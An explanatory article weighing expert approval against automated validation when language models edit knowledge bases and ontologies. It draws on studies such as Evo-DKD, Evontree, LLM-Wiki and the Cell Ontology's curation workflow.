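# Human review or automated checks when a language model edits its own knowledge base

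## What it means for a language model to edit its own knowledge base

A knowledge base is a collection of statements that a computer system uses to answer questions or carry out tasks. People have usually written and corrected those statements by hand. In some newer systems, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, adds facts and revises definitions, then uses them in later work. A knowledge base counts as the model's own when the model both writes to it and reads from it. Each change the model proposes then needs approval from an expert, a test by a program, or both.

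Letting a language model edit its own knowledge base is attractive mostly because it saves labor. Biologists interpret their experiments with the Gene Ontology, a large shared catalog of terms for what genes do, and clinicians describe patients' symptoms with similar resources. Manda (2025) argues in *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research* that experts cannot update these catalogs as fast as biomedical knowledge grows. Users seem to agree. Hegde, Vendetti and colleagues (2024) report in *A Change Language for Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs* that only 17% of the people they surveyed, who build or use such catalogs, were very or extremely satisfied with how long a requested change took to appear.

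### Facts, rules and the model's weights

A very small medical knowledge base might contain the fact (Metformin, treats, Type 2 Diabetes). This example comes from *Evo-DKD* (Raman, R and Ragav, 2026), which presents a design for a model that updates its own knowledge base. A fact written as a subject, relation and object is called a triple. A second triple, (Type 2 Diabetes, subclassOf, Disease), classifies the condition as a disease, and a third classifies metformin as a drug.

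The knowledge base can also hold rules, or axioms. One might state that nothing is both a drug and a disease, and another that the relation "treats" runs from a drug to a disease. The ontology is the part that defines the classes, the relations and these rules. In *Ontology change*, Flouris, Manakanatas and colleagues (2007) write it as a pair ⟨S, A⟩, where S is the vocabulary and A is the set of axioms that specify how to interpret it. A program called a reasoner can work out what follows from the axioms. If somebody enters (Metformin, subclassOf, Disease), the reasoner combines that with the rule about drugs and diseases and reports a contradiction.

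Many stores are much less formal. In *LLM Wiki*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) published a pattern for personal knowledge bases that a language model builds. According to the journalist Casey Newton in *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, Karpathy puts source documents in a folder, and the model organizes their contents into a wiki of plain text pages, which it updates as new material arrives. A wiki like this has no axioms for a reasoner to use.

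Both kinds of store sit outside the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so editing a store doesn't change the weights. According to *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey of stores that hold linked records, memory affects a model's behavior mainly through the prompt, the text that the model reads before it responds. Software retrieves the relevant records and adds them to the prompt, so an edit has no effect until something retrieves it. A person can also open the store, find a bad statement and remove it, which is far harder to do with information encoded in the weights.

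A knowledge base can work better for the model that edited it than for other models. In *EvoOntology*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models each refine a copy of the same ontology for research questions about companies' annual filings, then gave each refined ontology to the other three models. Every model scored at least 5.7 points lower with another model's ontology than with its own.

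### One edit, from proposal to next reading

In an example from Raman and colleagues, the store began with three triples, about aspirin, metformin and ibuprofen. When asked which drugs people use for weight loss in diabetes, the system replied that its facts contained nothing on the subject. A user then supplied the sentence "Ozempic helps manage weight loss in diabetic patients." The model turned this into a triple, (Ozempic, manages, weight), and a one-line explanation that doctors recommend Ozempic to help manage weight loss in diabetes.

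In the design, software next checks the proposed edit against the store's constraints and looks for duplicates. Then the same model, or a separate one, is prompted to judge, yes or no, whether the explanation justifies adding the relation. If the edit fails, it may be discarded or sent to a person for closer review. Otherwise, it enters the store and the model's next prompt includes it. When the system received the weight-loss question again, it retrieved the new triple with its explanation and answered that Ozempic was a recommended treatment.

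The user had not mentioned any recommendation. That idea first appears in the model's explanation, which the system stored next to the triple and retrieved with it, and the idea probably reached the answer that way. The triple also omits the word "loss" and the restriction to people with diabetes. These errors are small, and the claim about Ozempic is roughly right, but they show how a knowledge base can end up with a statement that nobody supplied.

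The demonstration is a limited example of the loop because different models wrote the triple and answered the question. The writer was TinyLlama, a small model, and the reader was one of Google's Gemini models. Raman and colleagues also describe their work as a controlled simulation on small synthetic datasets.

Automated validation is any check that accepts or rejects an edit without a person. Most such checks are either consistency tests or factual-support checks. A consistency test determines whether the edit conflicts with the ontology's axioms or constraints. A factual-support check looks for support for the edit's content, such as an explanation, a source document or another model's agreement. The false triple (Metformin, treats, Influenza) would pass a consistency test, since influenza is a disease, so only a factual-support check could stop it.

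Chong and colleagues' software tests an edit by running the model on a set of validation questions twice, once with the current ontology and once with the edited one, and keeps the edit only if the score improves by a set margin. On the benchmark they used, four models averaged 81.8 with the starting ontology and 89.5 with the one refined using this test. When the software accepted every edit instead, the average was 78.3, which is lower than with no edits.

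### Kinds of edit

The Ozempic triple is a fact edit, a change to a statement about particular things. A schema edit changes the classes, relations or axioms. For example, if the model proposes letting "treats" also link a drug to a symptom, the edit would change only one line of the ontology, but the consistency test would then accept many triples it used to reject. A bad schema edit can therefore weaken the test that later edits have to meet, while a bad fact edit puts one wrong statement in the store.

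The distinction predates language models. *Guidelines for a Dynamic Ontology* (2012) separates operations on an ontology's schema from operations on its data. Chong and colleagues' software keeps schema and content in separate layers, with a third layer for the tools the model uses to query them. When they allowed edits only to the schema layer, the average score ended 8.7 points below the starting ontology's. Edits to content alone lowered the score by 3.6 points, while edits to all three layers raised it by 7.7. They apparently left the before-and-after test on throughout. If so, some edits that improved results on the validation questions worsened them on the final ones.

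Edits also differ in how they affect material already in the store. An addition usually leaves it unchanged. Deletions are harder because they can make what remains ambiguous. Maedche, Motik and colleagues give an example in *User-driven Ontology Evolution Management*, where the relation "eats" links the concept Jaguar to the concept Person. Deleting Person also removes the relation, and then nothing in the ontology indicates whether a jaguar is a cat or a car.

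Anyone deleting a concept from the middle of a hierarchy must also decide what happens to the concepts beneath it. They can be deleted too, moved up to the deleted concept's parent, or attached to the root. Undoing the deletion later requires restoring the original arrangement as well as the concept itself. Curators of biomedical ontologies can instead mark a term as obsolete, so that people stop using it while the record stays in place. Hegde and colleagues list this separately from deletion. A merge replaces several concepts with one and pools everything filed under them, so reversing it requires knowing which concept each item came from.

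Much of the work on model-edited stores concerns additions. Raman and colleagues leave removing sub-hierarchies and merging duplicates to future work. *NeSyFS* (2026), a framework for AI agents that see only part of their surroundings, does include deletion. After each observation, the model compares the new triples with stored triples about the same objects, and the software replaces any stored triples the model judges outdated.

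Replacing a fact can also undermine conclusions based on it. *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives the example of a company that amends a quarterly filing. A research summary and a stored operating margin both used the old profit figure, so both have to be updated to reflect the corrected one, while the original record stays in the history.

### How people handled changes before language models

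Researchers call this subject ontology evolution, which the survey *Ontology evolution* (2015) describes as keeping an ontology up to date with its domain and with the needs of the systems that use it. In the early 2000s Maedche and colleagues divided the process into six phases, which Flouris and colleagues later illustrated with the example of removing a concept, C. An engineer first decides to remove C (capture) and expresses the decision as a formal operation, "Remove Concept" (representation). The third phase is deciding what else must change, for instance whether to delete the items filed under C or reclassify them under a broader concept (semantics of change). Software then makes and logs the changes (implementation) and passes them on to whatever depends on the ontology (propagation). Finally, the engineer reviews the result and can undo it (validation).

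Flouris and colleagues consider the semantics phase probably the most crucial, because it exposes the side effects of a change. Maedche and colleagues wanted software to list every implication of a change before making it, so that the user could approve or cancel the whole list. They also wanted a log of each change's author, time and cause. *Guidelines for a Dynamic Ontology* repeats the principle that nobody should validate a change without previewing its impact.

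In ontology evolution, the engineer both proposed and approved changes, so it is not a simple precedent for expert approval. Flouris and colleagues note that ontology evolution algorithms assume human participation, with an engineer specifying the changes. Software then traced the consequences. Maedche and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect people to understand an entire ontology and its interdependencies. One exception was NELL, which Raman and colleagues cite. It continuously updated its ontology with facts from web pages, using hand-built extraction modules.

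Biomedical work still uses this arrangement. Hegde and colleagues built a program, Ontobot, that reads requests such as "move 'Parkinson disease' under 'neurodegenerative disease'" and drafts the change to the ontology file. At least one curator must approve the change before it goes in. When a language model edits its own knowledge base, the model rather than a person proposes the changes, and it may propose hundreds at once.

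### Counting the errors that get through

Any check on those proposals, whether by a program or a person, can miss a wrong edit or flag a correct one. The catch rate is the share of wrong edits that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct edits that it flags. Users of the store care more about the accepted-error share, which is the share of passed edits that are wrong.

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 edits, 200 of them wrong, and a check flags 60% of the wrong edits and 5% of the correct ones.

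| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong edits | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Correct edits | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| All edits | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Of the 840 edits that pass, 80 are wrong, which gives an accepted-error share of 9.5%. With no check at all it would have been 20%. In general, if p is the share of proposals that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

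accepted-error share = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The result depends heavily on p, which is a property of the model making the proposals rather than of the check. If only 50 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, about 2% of those accepted by the same check would be wrong. If 500 were wrong, the share would be about 30%. The catch rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many errors will end up in the store.

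The table also gives a rough idea of what a human reviewer could add. A reviewer who reads only the flagged edits has 160 to check instead of 1,000 and can approve the 40 correct ones, but never sees the 80 errors that passed. The measure counts every error equally, whether it is a wrong axiom or a wrong date.

### Three positions on who decides

The design by Raman and colleagues applies every edit that passes automated checks. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes that an expert approve every edit before it takes effect, for concepts that AI agents come across in their work. Manda would also leave approval to human experts. A third approach is to send only the risky edits to a person and apply the rest without human review.

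Deciding which edits are risky is itself a judgment. *Continuous Ontology Assurance through External Resources* (2026) describes a project in which a language model assessed an ontology's links to Wikipedia. Nobody further checked the existing links that the model supported. A person reviewed the replacements it proposed and confirmed them all. For a third group, the researchers reviewed the first ten assessments and then approved the whole package, leaving closer checks of relevance to a separate process.

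## The case for applying edits automatically

The first argument for applying edits automatically is that human work is expensive. Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge built by a small group of experts, cost an estimated $120 million to develop. *How much is a triple* (Paulheim, 2018) puts that at $2 to $6 per axiom. A language model can draft a statement for well under a cent, so if a person has to read every draft, the reading accounts for nearly the whole cost. The Cyc figure somewhat overstates the saving, because Cyc's experts wrote their axioms from scratch, which takes longer than approving a finished edit.

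Review also delays correct edits, leaving the store wrong or incomplete while they wait. Take the earlier example of 1,000 proposed edits, where the automated check passed 760 correct edits and 80 wrong ones, and suppose that expert review takes ten days and never makes a mistake. Applying the passed edits at once puts 760 correct facts into use ten days sooner, a gain of 7,600 fact-days. The 80 errors would have to last 95 days each to cancel that gain, so by this measure automation is better for a store where people notice and fix mistakes within weeks. This comparison treats a missing fact and a wrong fact as equally harmful, which is reasonable for a company's address book but much less so for drug doses.

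Karpathy thinks people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the wiki's value. One new source can require changes to 10 or 15 pages. A model doesn't get bored by this work, so he thinks maintenance takes almost no effort. Version control also keeps every past version of his wiki's text files, so the owner can reverse a bad change. Karpathy still prefers to add sources one at a time, read the summaries and check the updates himself, but he leaves it to others whether to process many at once with less supervision. Newton wrote in Platformer that his wiki was easily the most useful thing he tried this year for his desk work, but he compared it to a vintage sports car because of the maintenance it needs.

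Some users go further than Karpathy. In a comment under his post, distorx describes a store of about 7,500 notes on a fleet of servers that stays current without the owner touching it. Scheduled programs copy much of the material from the live systems, such as network inventories and lists of software commands. Automation is easier to justify here than for a model that summarizes medical articles, because a program that reads a server's settings has little room to misinterpret them and overwrites any bad note the next time it runs.

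### How Evo-DKD writes an edit

Raman and colleagues also make an argument about accountability. Their design, Evo-DKD, stores every new fact with a written explanation that people can audit later. The model must also, in their words, "convince itself" of a fact before adding it. They expect such systems to dramatically cut the cost of maintaining company databases and to keep scientific ontologies current with the latest published findings.

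The design gives a language model two decoders, the components that produce output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. One decoder writes the edit as a triple, and the other writes a justification in ordinary English. A gate decides at each token how to blend the two. Raman and colleagues liken it to a choice between a "symbol expert" and a "text expert". In its simplest form, a gate of this type is a weighted average:

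P(next token) = g · P_symbol(next token) + (1 − g) · P_text(next token)

Here g is a number between 0 and 1 that the model recomputes from the context at every token. When g is near 1, the output follows the decoder that writes triples, and when g is near 0, it follows the decoder that writes English. This is meant to let reasoning in the text influence the triple while the model is still writing it.

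Raman and colleagues lacked the graphics processors to train this gate, so they simulated the two decoders by prompting a single model to write a triple and then an explanation. Because the model had already finished the triple when it began to explain it, the explanation could make the triple sound reasonable but could not improve it.

### The Ozempic edit, check by check

In Evo-DKD's design, the edit then goes through the constraint check, the duplicate search and the yes-or-no question about its explanation. These checks might catch little. In the Ozempic edit, for example, the triple (Ozempic, manages, weight) left out the restriction to diabetic patients, and the explanation added that doctors recommend the drug.

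The constraint check would probably find nothing, because the store held just three facts, all about other drugs, and none conflicts with the new one. The duplicate search would find nothing either, because Ozempic was new to the store. The answer to the remaining yes-or-no question is almost certainly yes, because the triple is close to a shortened version of the explanation, which therefore seems to support it.

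The missing restriction is hard to spot at this stage because the explanation still mentions diabetes, so a reader could think it is compatible with the triple. The claim about doctors is even harder to spot. A model would have to compare the explanation with the user's sentence to notice that the claim was added, but this step only checks whether the explanation supports the triple.

In the demonstration, the triple went into the store immediately, and Raman and colleagues mention no check. The Gemini model that answered the weight-loss question could use only the two stored facts closest in meaning to the question, with their explanations. That restriction should keep answers grounded, but here it gave the invented recommendation the same standing as the fact the user had supplied.

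This weakens the argument about accountability. Someone who audits the store later will find a sentence about doctors' recommendations and no sign that the model made it up. A copy of the user's sentence would have been more useful and easier to produce.

### What the Evo-DKD experiments measured

Raman and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 600 synthetic examples and tested it on 120 more, 40 each from healthcare, cultural heritage and semantic search. They prompted the same model to write only triples, only explanations, or both. TinyLlama is very small by current standards, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what a leading model would do.

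Raman and colleagues report a precision of 0.98, where precision is the share of the model's output that counts as correct. They also scored how often the model's triple matched the reference triple, allowing for differences in wording. Those scores were only somewhat above 0.7 in healthcare, the best of the three subjects, and very low in semantic search, so a precision of 0.98 doesn't imply that only 2% of accepted edits would be wrong. Both results could hold if the model often produced no usable triple, or if the precision measure gives credit for partial matches. Either way, the examples test whether a model can turn an input into the expected triple, not whether the triple is true.

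It is also unclear whether writing explanations helps. In healthcare, the prompt for triples alone also scored above 0.7, but in cultural heritage the combined prompt did clearly better. The explanation-only prompt scored zero on triples in every subject only because it doesn't produce any.

Raman and colleagues also had an "LLM judge" score the outputs, and it gave those from the combined prompt higher scores. They take this as evidence that the explanations are accurate and well supported. The judge was lvwerra's *distilbert-imdb*, a small version of DistilBERT fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews labeled positive or negative. It correctly classified 92.8% of the reviews in its evaluation set. Such a classifier detects favorable language. It would probably score "Doctors recommend Ozempic" well and a true warning about a drug's side effects badly, so its scores are no evidence that an explanation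 supports a fact.

None of the experiments measured the validation step, which is the largest gap. Raman and colleagues varied the prompts that generate edits, but they did not feed wrong edits to the checks and count how many got through, or compare a store built with the checks to one built without them. Evo-DKD's catch rate and false-alarm rate are therefore unknown. Comparing stores built with and without checks can matter a lot, because when Chong and colleagues' software accepted every edit, the models did worse than with no edits at all.

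Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are only as good as the information the model has or receives. They say Evo-DKD might therefore miss important updates in critical fields, and suggest letting the model search for evidence when its confidence is low. This dependence can also let errors in, since a model with false information can write a fluent justification for it and then approve the resulting edit.

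### An automatic filter with measured results

*Evontree* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for automatic filtering, though on a related problem. It extracted facts from a medical language model as triples, filtered them without human help, and used those that passed to train the model further. The facts were stored in the model's weights rather than in an external knowledge base, but the filtering would work the same way for either.

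The filter has two stages. In the first, software presents each triple to the model as a true-or-false statement in several wordings, and passes it only if the model's confidence in "true" exceeds a threshold for every wording. The second stage uses the rule that if x is a synonym of y, and y is a subclass of z, then x is a subclass of z. For example, "muscle fiber" is a synonym of "muscle cell", and a muscle cell is a kind of cell, so a muscle fiber should be a kind of cell. When the model has confirmed all three statements, the filter keeps the two about subclasses, on the theory that three errors are unlikely to satisfy the rule.

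Two other language models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, then judged how many of the triples were correct. The table gives the results for subclass triples, with the number of wrong ones calculated from the accuracy.

| Subclass triples | Number | Correct | Wrong (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As first written | 58,309 | 47.8% | 30,400 |
| Confirmed by the model | 24,276 | 72.6% | 6,600 |
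| Also supported by the rule | 14,169 | 74.8% | 3,600 |

Asking the model to confirm its own triples had a catch rate of about 78% and a false-alarm rate of about 37%. This was an improvement, and it required no experts. The rule helped much less at this stage, removing about 46% of the remaining wrong triples but also about 40% of the correct ones. It was more useful when software combined the surviving triples to derive new ones. About 75% of the derived triples were correct with the rule, compared with 56% without it.

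A quarter of the triples that passed both stages were still wrong, which few people would accept in a medical knowledge base. Supporters of automation can fairly reply that the model was small and started with more wrong triples than right ones. If only 5% of its proposals had been wrong, and the confirmation stage had kept the same catch and false-alarm rates, about 2% of the accepted triples would have been wrong. This estimate may be optimistic because it assumes that a stronger model would catch the same share of its own mistakes, and the errors a good model still makes tend to be ones it also rates as true.

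### The Error Book

Some designers expect errors to get in and concentrate on repairing them. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-Wiki, a working version of Karpathy's pattern built at Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat. A file called the Error Book records what goes wrong as the model writes and updates the pages.

For each new passage, the model picks up to five existing pages that seem relevant and drafts changes. Ordinary code then tests the draft for structural faults, such as a link to a page that doesn't exist. A language model compares the draft's claims with the source the page cites, and another check samples related pages for contradictions. The system traces each error to a likely cause. For example, if the model added a link without looking at the index, the system writes a rule against linking to pages that aren't in the index and adds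 it to the prompt for later batches. The system periodically retests the affected pages and closes the error's entry if the error is gone.

Ming and colleagues sort the errors into seven types. The table shows each type's share of all errors detected across the four wikis they built.

| Error | What goes wrong | Share of detected errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangling link | A link leads to a page that doesn't exist | 29–64% |
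| Malformed reference | A source citation has the wrong format | 19–29% |
| Incomplete page | A required section is missing | 2–9% |
| Index inconsistency | The index doesn't match the files | 2–11% |
| Unseen overwrite | The model changes a page it hadn't selected | 2–4% |
| Unsupported fact | The cited source doesn't back a claim | 6–13% |
| Contradiction | Related pages disagree | 2–7% |

Only the last two types concern whether the content is right, and together they made up 8% to 20% of the detected errors, depending on the wiki. The true share of content errors could well be higher, because code can find a broken link with near certainty, while finding an unsupported fact depends on a model's judgment. Ming and colleagues don't report how many errors of either kind went undetected.

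Code repairs structural faults before a draft enters the wiki, but a draft with an unsupported claim goes in anyway, and a language model fixes it later, after a set number of articles. At the end of construction, the system alternates between code repairs and model repairs for three rounds. Fixing claims later works when a wiki is complete before anyone consults it. In a wiki that people use every day, a false claim could affect answers before it is fixed, as well as any pages the model writes with that claim in its context.

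The Error Book improves results. Ming and colleagues tested LLM-Wiki on three sets of 500 questions that require facts from several documents. They scored the answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. Without the Error Book, F1 fell from 0.839 to 0.801 on HotpotQA, from 0.739 to 0.699 on MuSiQue and from 0.911 to 0.877 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On HotpotQA, LLM-Wiki would then have scored below its strongest competitor, LightRAG, which scored 0.819.

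The comparison removed the prompt rules, the code repairs and the model repairs all at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting facts. Working links probably account for a good part of it. To find out when the father of John V, Prince of Anhalt-Zerbst, died, the system reads the page on John, follows a link to Ernest I and finds the date there. If that link is broken, the system may never find the date, even if every statement in the wiki is true.

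Scale is the strongest point in LLM-Wiki's favor. The wiki for 2WikiMultiHopQA had 5,825 knowledge pages. An expert spending two minutes on each would need 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them once, and the pages keep changing as documents arrive. Ming and colleagues' system also handles provenance better than Evo-DKD. Each page cites its sources, and the system keeps the original articles, so an auditor can compare a claim with the text behind it.

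Rewriting sources as pages has a drawback, though. On another test, AuthTrace, LLM-Wiki had the best overall score, 70.4 against 68.3 for the nearest rival, HippoRAG 2. But when the answer was in a single document, LLM-Wiki scored 76.0 and HippoRAG 2 scored 78.3. Ming and colleagues attribute this to the model sometimes dropping fine details when it condenses a source. The Ozempic triple lost the mention of diabetic patients in much the same way.

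### A simulated team of ontology engineers

Another approach is to have a language model play all the people who would normally debate an ontology. *Automating agentic collaborative ontology engineering with role-playing simulation of LLM-powered agents* (Soularidis, Doumanas and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM4ACOE, in which a single prompt assigns the model three roles. The domain expert contributes the terminology, the knowledge engineer turns it into formal classes and relations, and the knowledge worker represents the people who will use the result. The model writes out their discussion, decides when it is finished, and produces an ontology, and nobody can intervene before then. The system creates an ontology from scratch instead of editing an existing one, so it is only indirectly relevant to schema edits.

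Soularidis and colleagues asked for an ontology for search and rescue during wildfires. The prompt included 18 questions the ontology should be able to answer. The system could also supply extracts from ten documents about real missions, a guide to the ontology language OWL, and worked examples of how an engineer reasons. An expert translated the 18 questions into formal queries and counted how many the ontology had the vocabulary to answer. The team also compared the ontology's classes and relations with those of an ontology that people had built for the same purpose.

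They first made 18 ontologies using three models. A reasoner found all 18 consistent, but those from GPT-4o could answer 52% of the questions on average, compared with 10% for those from Gemini Pro and less than 1% for those from Claude Sonnet. A nearly empty ontology can pass a consistency check because it has few statements that could contradict each other.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o answered 39% of the questions with no extra material and 55% when given all the material at once. It did best, at 59%, when given the material in stages, starting with the mission documents, followed by the OWL guide and then the worked examples. Even then, the ontologies contained only 24% of the classes in the human-built one. That figure slightly understates the model's ability, since in some other runs it included sensible classes that the people had left out, such as one for rescue missions. The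 59% is a more serious shortfall because the model had seen the questions in advance.

The simulated discussion also missed some obvious mistakes. In half the runs where the model had the OWL guide, it tried to import another ontology from a made-up address that the guide used as an example. Some of the wildfire ontologies also contained classes called Father, Son and Daughter, taken from the guide's examples. A real domain expert would have objected to these. Soularidis and colleagues conclude that the three roles shared the same information and failed to adopt different perspectives.

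Using different models, each with its own sources, might produce more useful disagreements, and Soularidis and colleagues plan to try that. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and current models would very likely include more of the necessary classes and fewer absurd ones. Still, the researchers set out to automate the whole process and ended up recommending that human experts refine and validate the ontology while the model is building it, as well as at the end.

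## The case for expert approval of every edit

The Cell Ontology, a shared catalog of cell types, already gives human experts the role that Soularidis and colleagues recommended. Its editors use language models to draft definitions and change the ontology file, but a curator must approve each change before it goes in. In *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics*, Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues (2026) call language models a core component of this work but still consider expert review essential. The Gene Ontology and several others are also experimenting with AI agents, according to *Staying in the Loop*, a guide for professionals who maintain such resources.

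The Cell Ontology is the best-documented case of experts approving a model's edits to a knowledge base that many others rely on. The model isn't strictly editing its own knowledge base, though, because people request the changes and the main users are biologists and databases.

### What a reasoner can't judge

The Cell Ontology used to classify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, as a type of epithelial cell. Tan and colleagues call this position defensible, but most biologists treat the two as separate categories. When the editors separated them, more than 40 cell types moved in the hierarchy. Either arrangement can pass an automated reasoner's logical checks, so choosing between them requires knowing how people in the field use the terms.

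Some of these decisions depend more on agreement than on fact. Single-cell measurements of gene activity have produced many candidate cell types, and the same group of cells often has different names in different studies. For breast tissue, researchers met and settled on labels that their community approved. A model could have suggested good labels, but a label is only useful if people in the field adopt it.

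Earlier versions of the Cell Ontology included the statement that taste receptor cells are part of the tongue. The ontology covers many kinds of animal, and arthropods have taste receptor cells but no tongue. The editors have since added axioms about which species have which cells, so a reasoner can now flag a statement like this before it goes in. This partly supports automation, since nobody has to catch this mistake by eye again, but people had to recognize the problem before they could write the rule.

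A valid term can also be the wrong one. *AI semantics for biomedical data integration* (McLaughlin, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that draft terms for the Experimental Factor Ontology, which databases use to label genetic studies, among other things. The agents look up identifiers in a directory of ontologies, which makes them less likely to invent one. An agent could still choose the valid term "kidney neoplasm" for a source about kidney cancer, even though a neoplasm can be benign.

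In one test, McLaughlin and colleagues gave the same request to their agents and to three expert curators. The request included a new term for "bronze diabetes", an outdated name for hemochromatosis, which the ontology already contained. The right edit was to add the old name as a synonym. The agents instead added it as a separate disease, which could split the data on one condition between two terms. Two of the three curators made the same mistake, which weakens the case for expert approval.

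### How many databases depend on one term

A mistake in a shared ontology can do more damage than one in a personal wiki. CELLxGENE, a large database of single-cell measurements, requires contributors to label their cells with Cell Ontology terms, and so do the Human Cell Atlas and another major atlas project. CELLxGENE's page for human T cells combines data filed under more than 60 narrower terms. If someone put a cell type under the wrong parent, its data would end up in the wrong group, and readers of the combined results would have little reason to suspect it. AlphaGenome, an AI model that predicts the effects of mutations, also uses the Cell Ontology during training data preparation and when it runs.

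Even more depends on each entry in the Gene Ontology. In *Empowering biological knowledgebases*, Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues (2026) count 1.2 million links between genes and functions that curators recorded from experiments. These support more than a billion further links that people or programs inferred, or over 800 for each curated one. Curators therefore aim for an error rate close to zero, far below that of Evontree's automatic filter.

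Corrections also take time to reach everyone who has copied or built on a term. In Hegde and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents said it was extremely or very important to stay informed about changes to the ontologies they use. Stopping a bad edit before release takes less work than having every user find out about it and repair their own data.

This is an argument for accurate checking, though, so it favors human checking only while people are more accurate than programs. If a program let through fewer errors than the curators did, the number of databases at risk would be a reason to use the program.

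### From request to approved edit

A change to the Cell Ontology starts as a request on GitHub, a website where people store files and discuss changes to them. An editor decides whether the request makes sense and whether it needs a literature search. If a search is needed, the editor uses Deep Search, a type of AI tool that reads many sources and writes a summary with references.

The editors use a standard prompt to request definitions of 80 to 120 words. Each definition must begin with the cell's general class and then give the features that distinguish the cell from others in that class. The model must cite a source for each key statement, and if it mentions a gene that identifies the cell, it must name the species in which researchers found that link. Editors sometimes run the prompt several times to get a better draft.

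The editor then checks the draft against its references, removes unsupported or irrelevant claims, and edits the text to meet the ontology's standards. The team used this method to expand and revise its coverage of tuft cells, which sense chemicals in the gut, airways and elsewhere. The ontology now has 23 tuft cell terms across ten organs, 12 of them new.

Once the text is ready, a coding agent, GitHub Copilot, edits the ontology file and opens a pull request. The proposed changes stay separate from the main version until someone merges them. Automated tests look for errors that could disrupt the reasoner or the databases that use the ontology. A curator then reviews the pull request, asks the agent for any corrections, and merges it.

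By the time of the paper, curators had merged 73 of Copilot's pull requests. Tan and colleagues don't report how many the curators rejected or how much they changed, so it is hard to tell how many errors the review prevented. They do report on longer descriptions of cell types, which a model wrote and experts had already reviewed once for CELLxGENE. The Cell Ontology's editors accepted 71% of those they looked at and left the rest for later. The other 29% weren't necessarily wrong, since editors also turn down descriptions that merely list subtypes.

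Many simple edits don't need a language model. The Cell Ontology accepts commands such as "rename CL:0002075 to 'brush cell of tracheobronchial tree'", written in KGCL, the change language that Hegde and colleagues developed. As with Ontobot, a program then prepares the pull request. People who would rather not learn the commands can fill in a form on BioPortal, a website for browsing biomedical ontologies. *BioPortal* (2025) presents the form as a way to shorten the wait for a curator's response.

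KGCL also makes edits easier to review. When a term moves from one parent to another, an ordinary comparison of the two versions of the file lists a deletion and an insertion, and the reviewer has to work out that they belong together. KGCL expresses this as a single move. An anatomist who has never opened an ontology file can judge an edit such as "change relationship between 'stomach' and 'digestive system' from 'is_a' to 'part_of'".

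For a schema edit, the curator also needs to know its consequences. The Cell Ontology's software can run a reasoner on the versions before and after the change and post a readable list of the differences on the pull request. For the endothelial edit, the list would include the dozens of cell types that moved although nobody had edited them directly. This is close to the preview that Maedche and colleagues wanted in the early 2000s.

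### Local edits and the whole hierarchy

The Dietary Lifestyle Ontology organizes concepts from questionnaires about eating habits. It began with 262 classes and 513 individual entries, according to *Developing a Dietary Lifestyle Ontology to Improve the Interoperability of Dietary Data* (2022). Its developers used a program called OOPS! to check for common mistakes. The program flagged thirst and hunger as possibly the same concept, and did the same for frying and sautéing. The developers had to reject both suggestions.

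Jung and colleagues later tested whether language models could help update this ontology. They gave four models 100 questionnaire items in English and Korean, and the models labeled the items and proposed new concepts. The researchers reconciled the four sets of proposals and had experts review the result. A model then added the concepts to the ontology, and experts corrected its work in Protégé, a standard program for editing ontologies.

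Claude Sonnet 4 was good at the local tasks of finding new concepts, detecting redundant ones and refining sections of the hierarchy, but improving the ontology as a whole "required systematic examination by human experts". Jung and colleagues conclude that models can speed up repetitive, local updates while people keep the overall structure sound.

One likely reason is that a local edit depends on a few neighboring terms, while a reorganization has to follow the same principle everywhere. The hierarchy in older versions of the Cell Ontology became inconsistent because people had sorted some epithelial cells by their origin in the embryo, some by shape and others by location. Each choice was reasonable on its own, but the mixture made it hard for a reasoner to classify new cells correctly. The editors are now replacing these groupings with one general category and using the reasoner to sort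 the cells by their recorded properties.

The dietary study supports expert control of large reorganizations more strongly than expert approval of every synonym. Its result may also become outdated quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in 2025, and a current model can read an ontology with fewer than a thousand entries in full before proposing a change.

### Someone to answer for the edit

When a researcher finds a strange classification in an ontology, it helps to have someone who can explain the decision and fix it. A pull request records the original request, the discussion and who approved the change. The Cell Ontology also credits contributors through ORCID, a system of permanent identifiers for researchers.

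Some projects also control who can ask for an edit. ai4curation's *AI Instructors Guide* describes a setup in which the agent responds only to people on a list of authorized controllers. The guide advises newcomers to begin with routine requests where a person has already done most of the thinking.

In the Experimental Factor Ontology, every term that an agent has added or updated lists "AI agent" as the editor. McLaughlin and colleagues want this label so that better models can recheck the terms later and developers can leave them out of training data. The label helps trace errors, but a user who wants to know why a disease is in a particular category can't ask the agent and needs the curator who approved the edit.

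Evo-DKD's stored explanations don't fill this role either, as the Ozempic edit showed. Asking the model again a year later would produce a new justification, which might have little to do with why it made the edit.

An organization can accept responsibility for edits that nobody read, much as a bank is responsible for payments its software makes. It could then correct errors and compensate the people affected. But it would usually have no one who had considered the edit and could defend it. A curator who approves edits without reading them can't defend them either, so a named approval is useful only if that person actually reviewed the edit.

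Accountability matters even more in regulated businesses, the setting for *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*. In the paper's plan, the system would suggest additions when agents keep meeting the same unknown concepts. Experts would approve or reject them, and software would merge the approved ones with a record of where they came from. Waiting for a concept to recur should also spare experts from reviewing rare or accidental terms.

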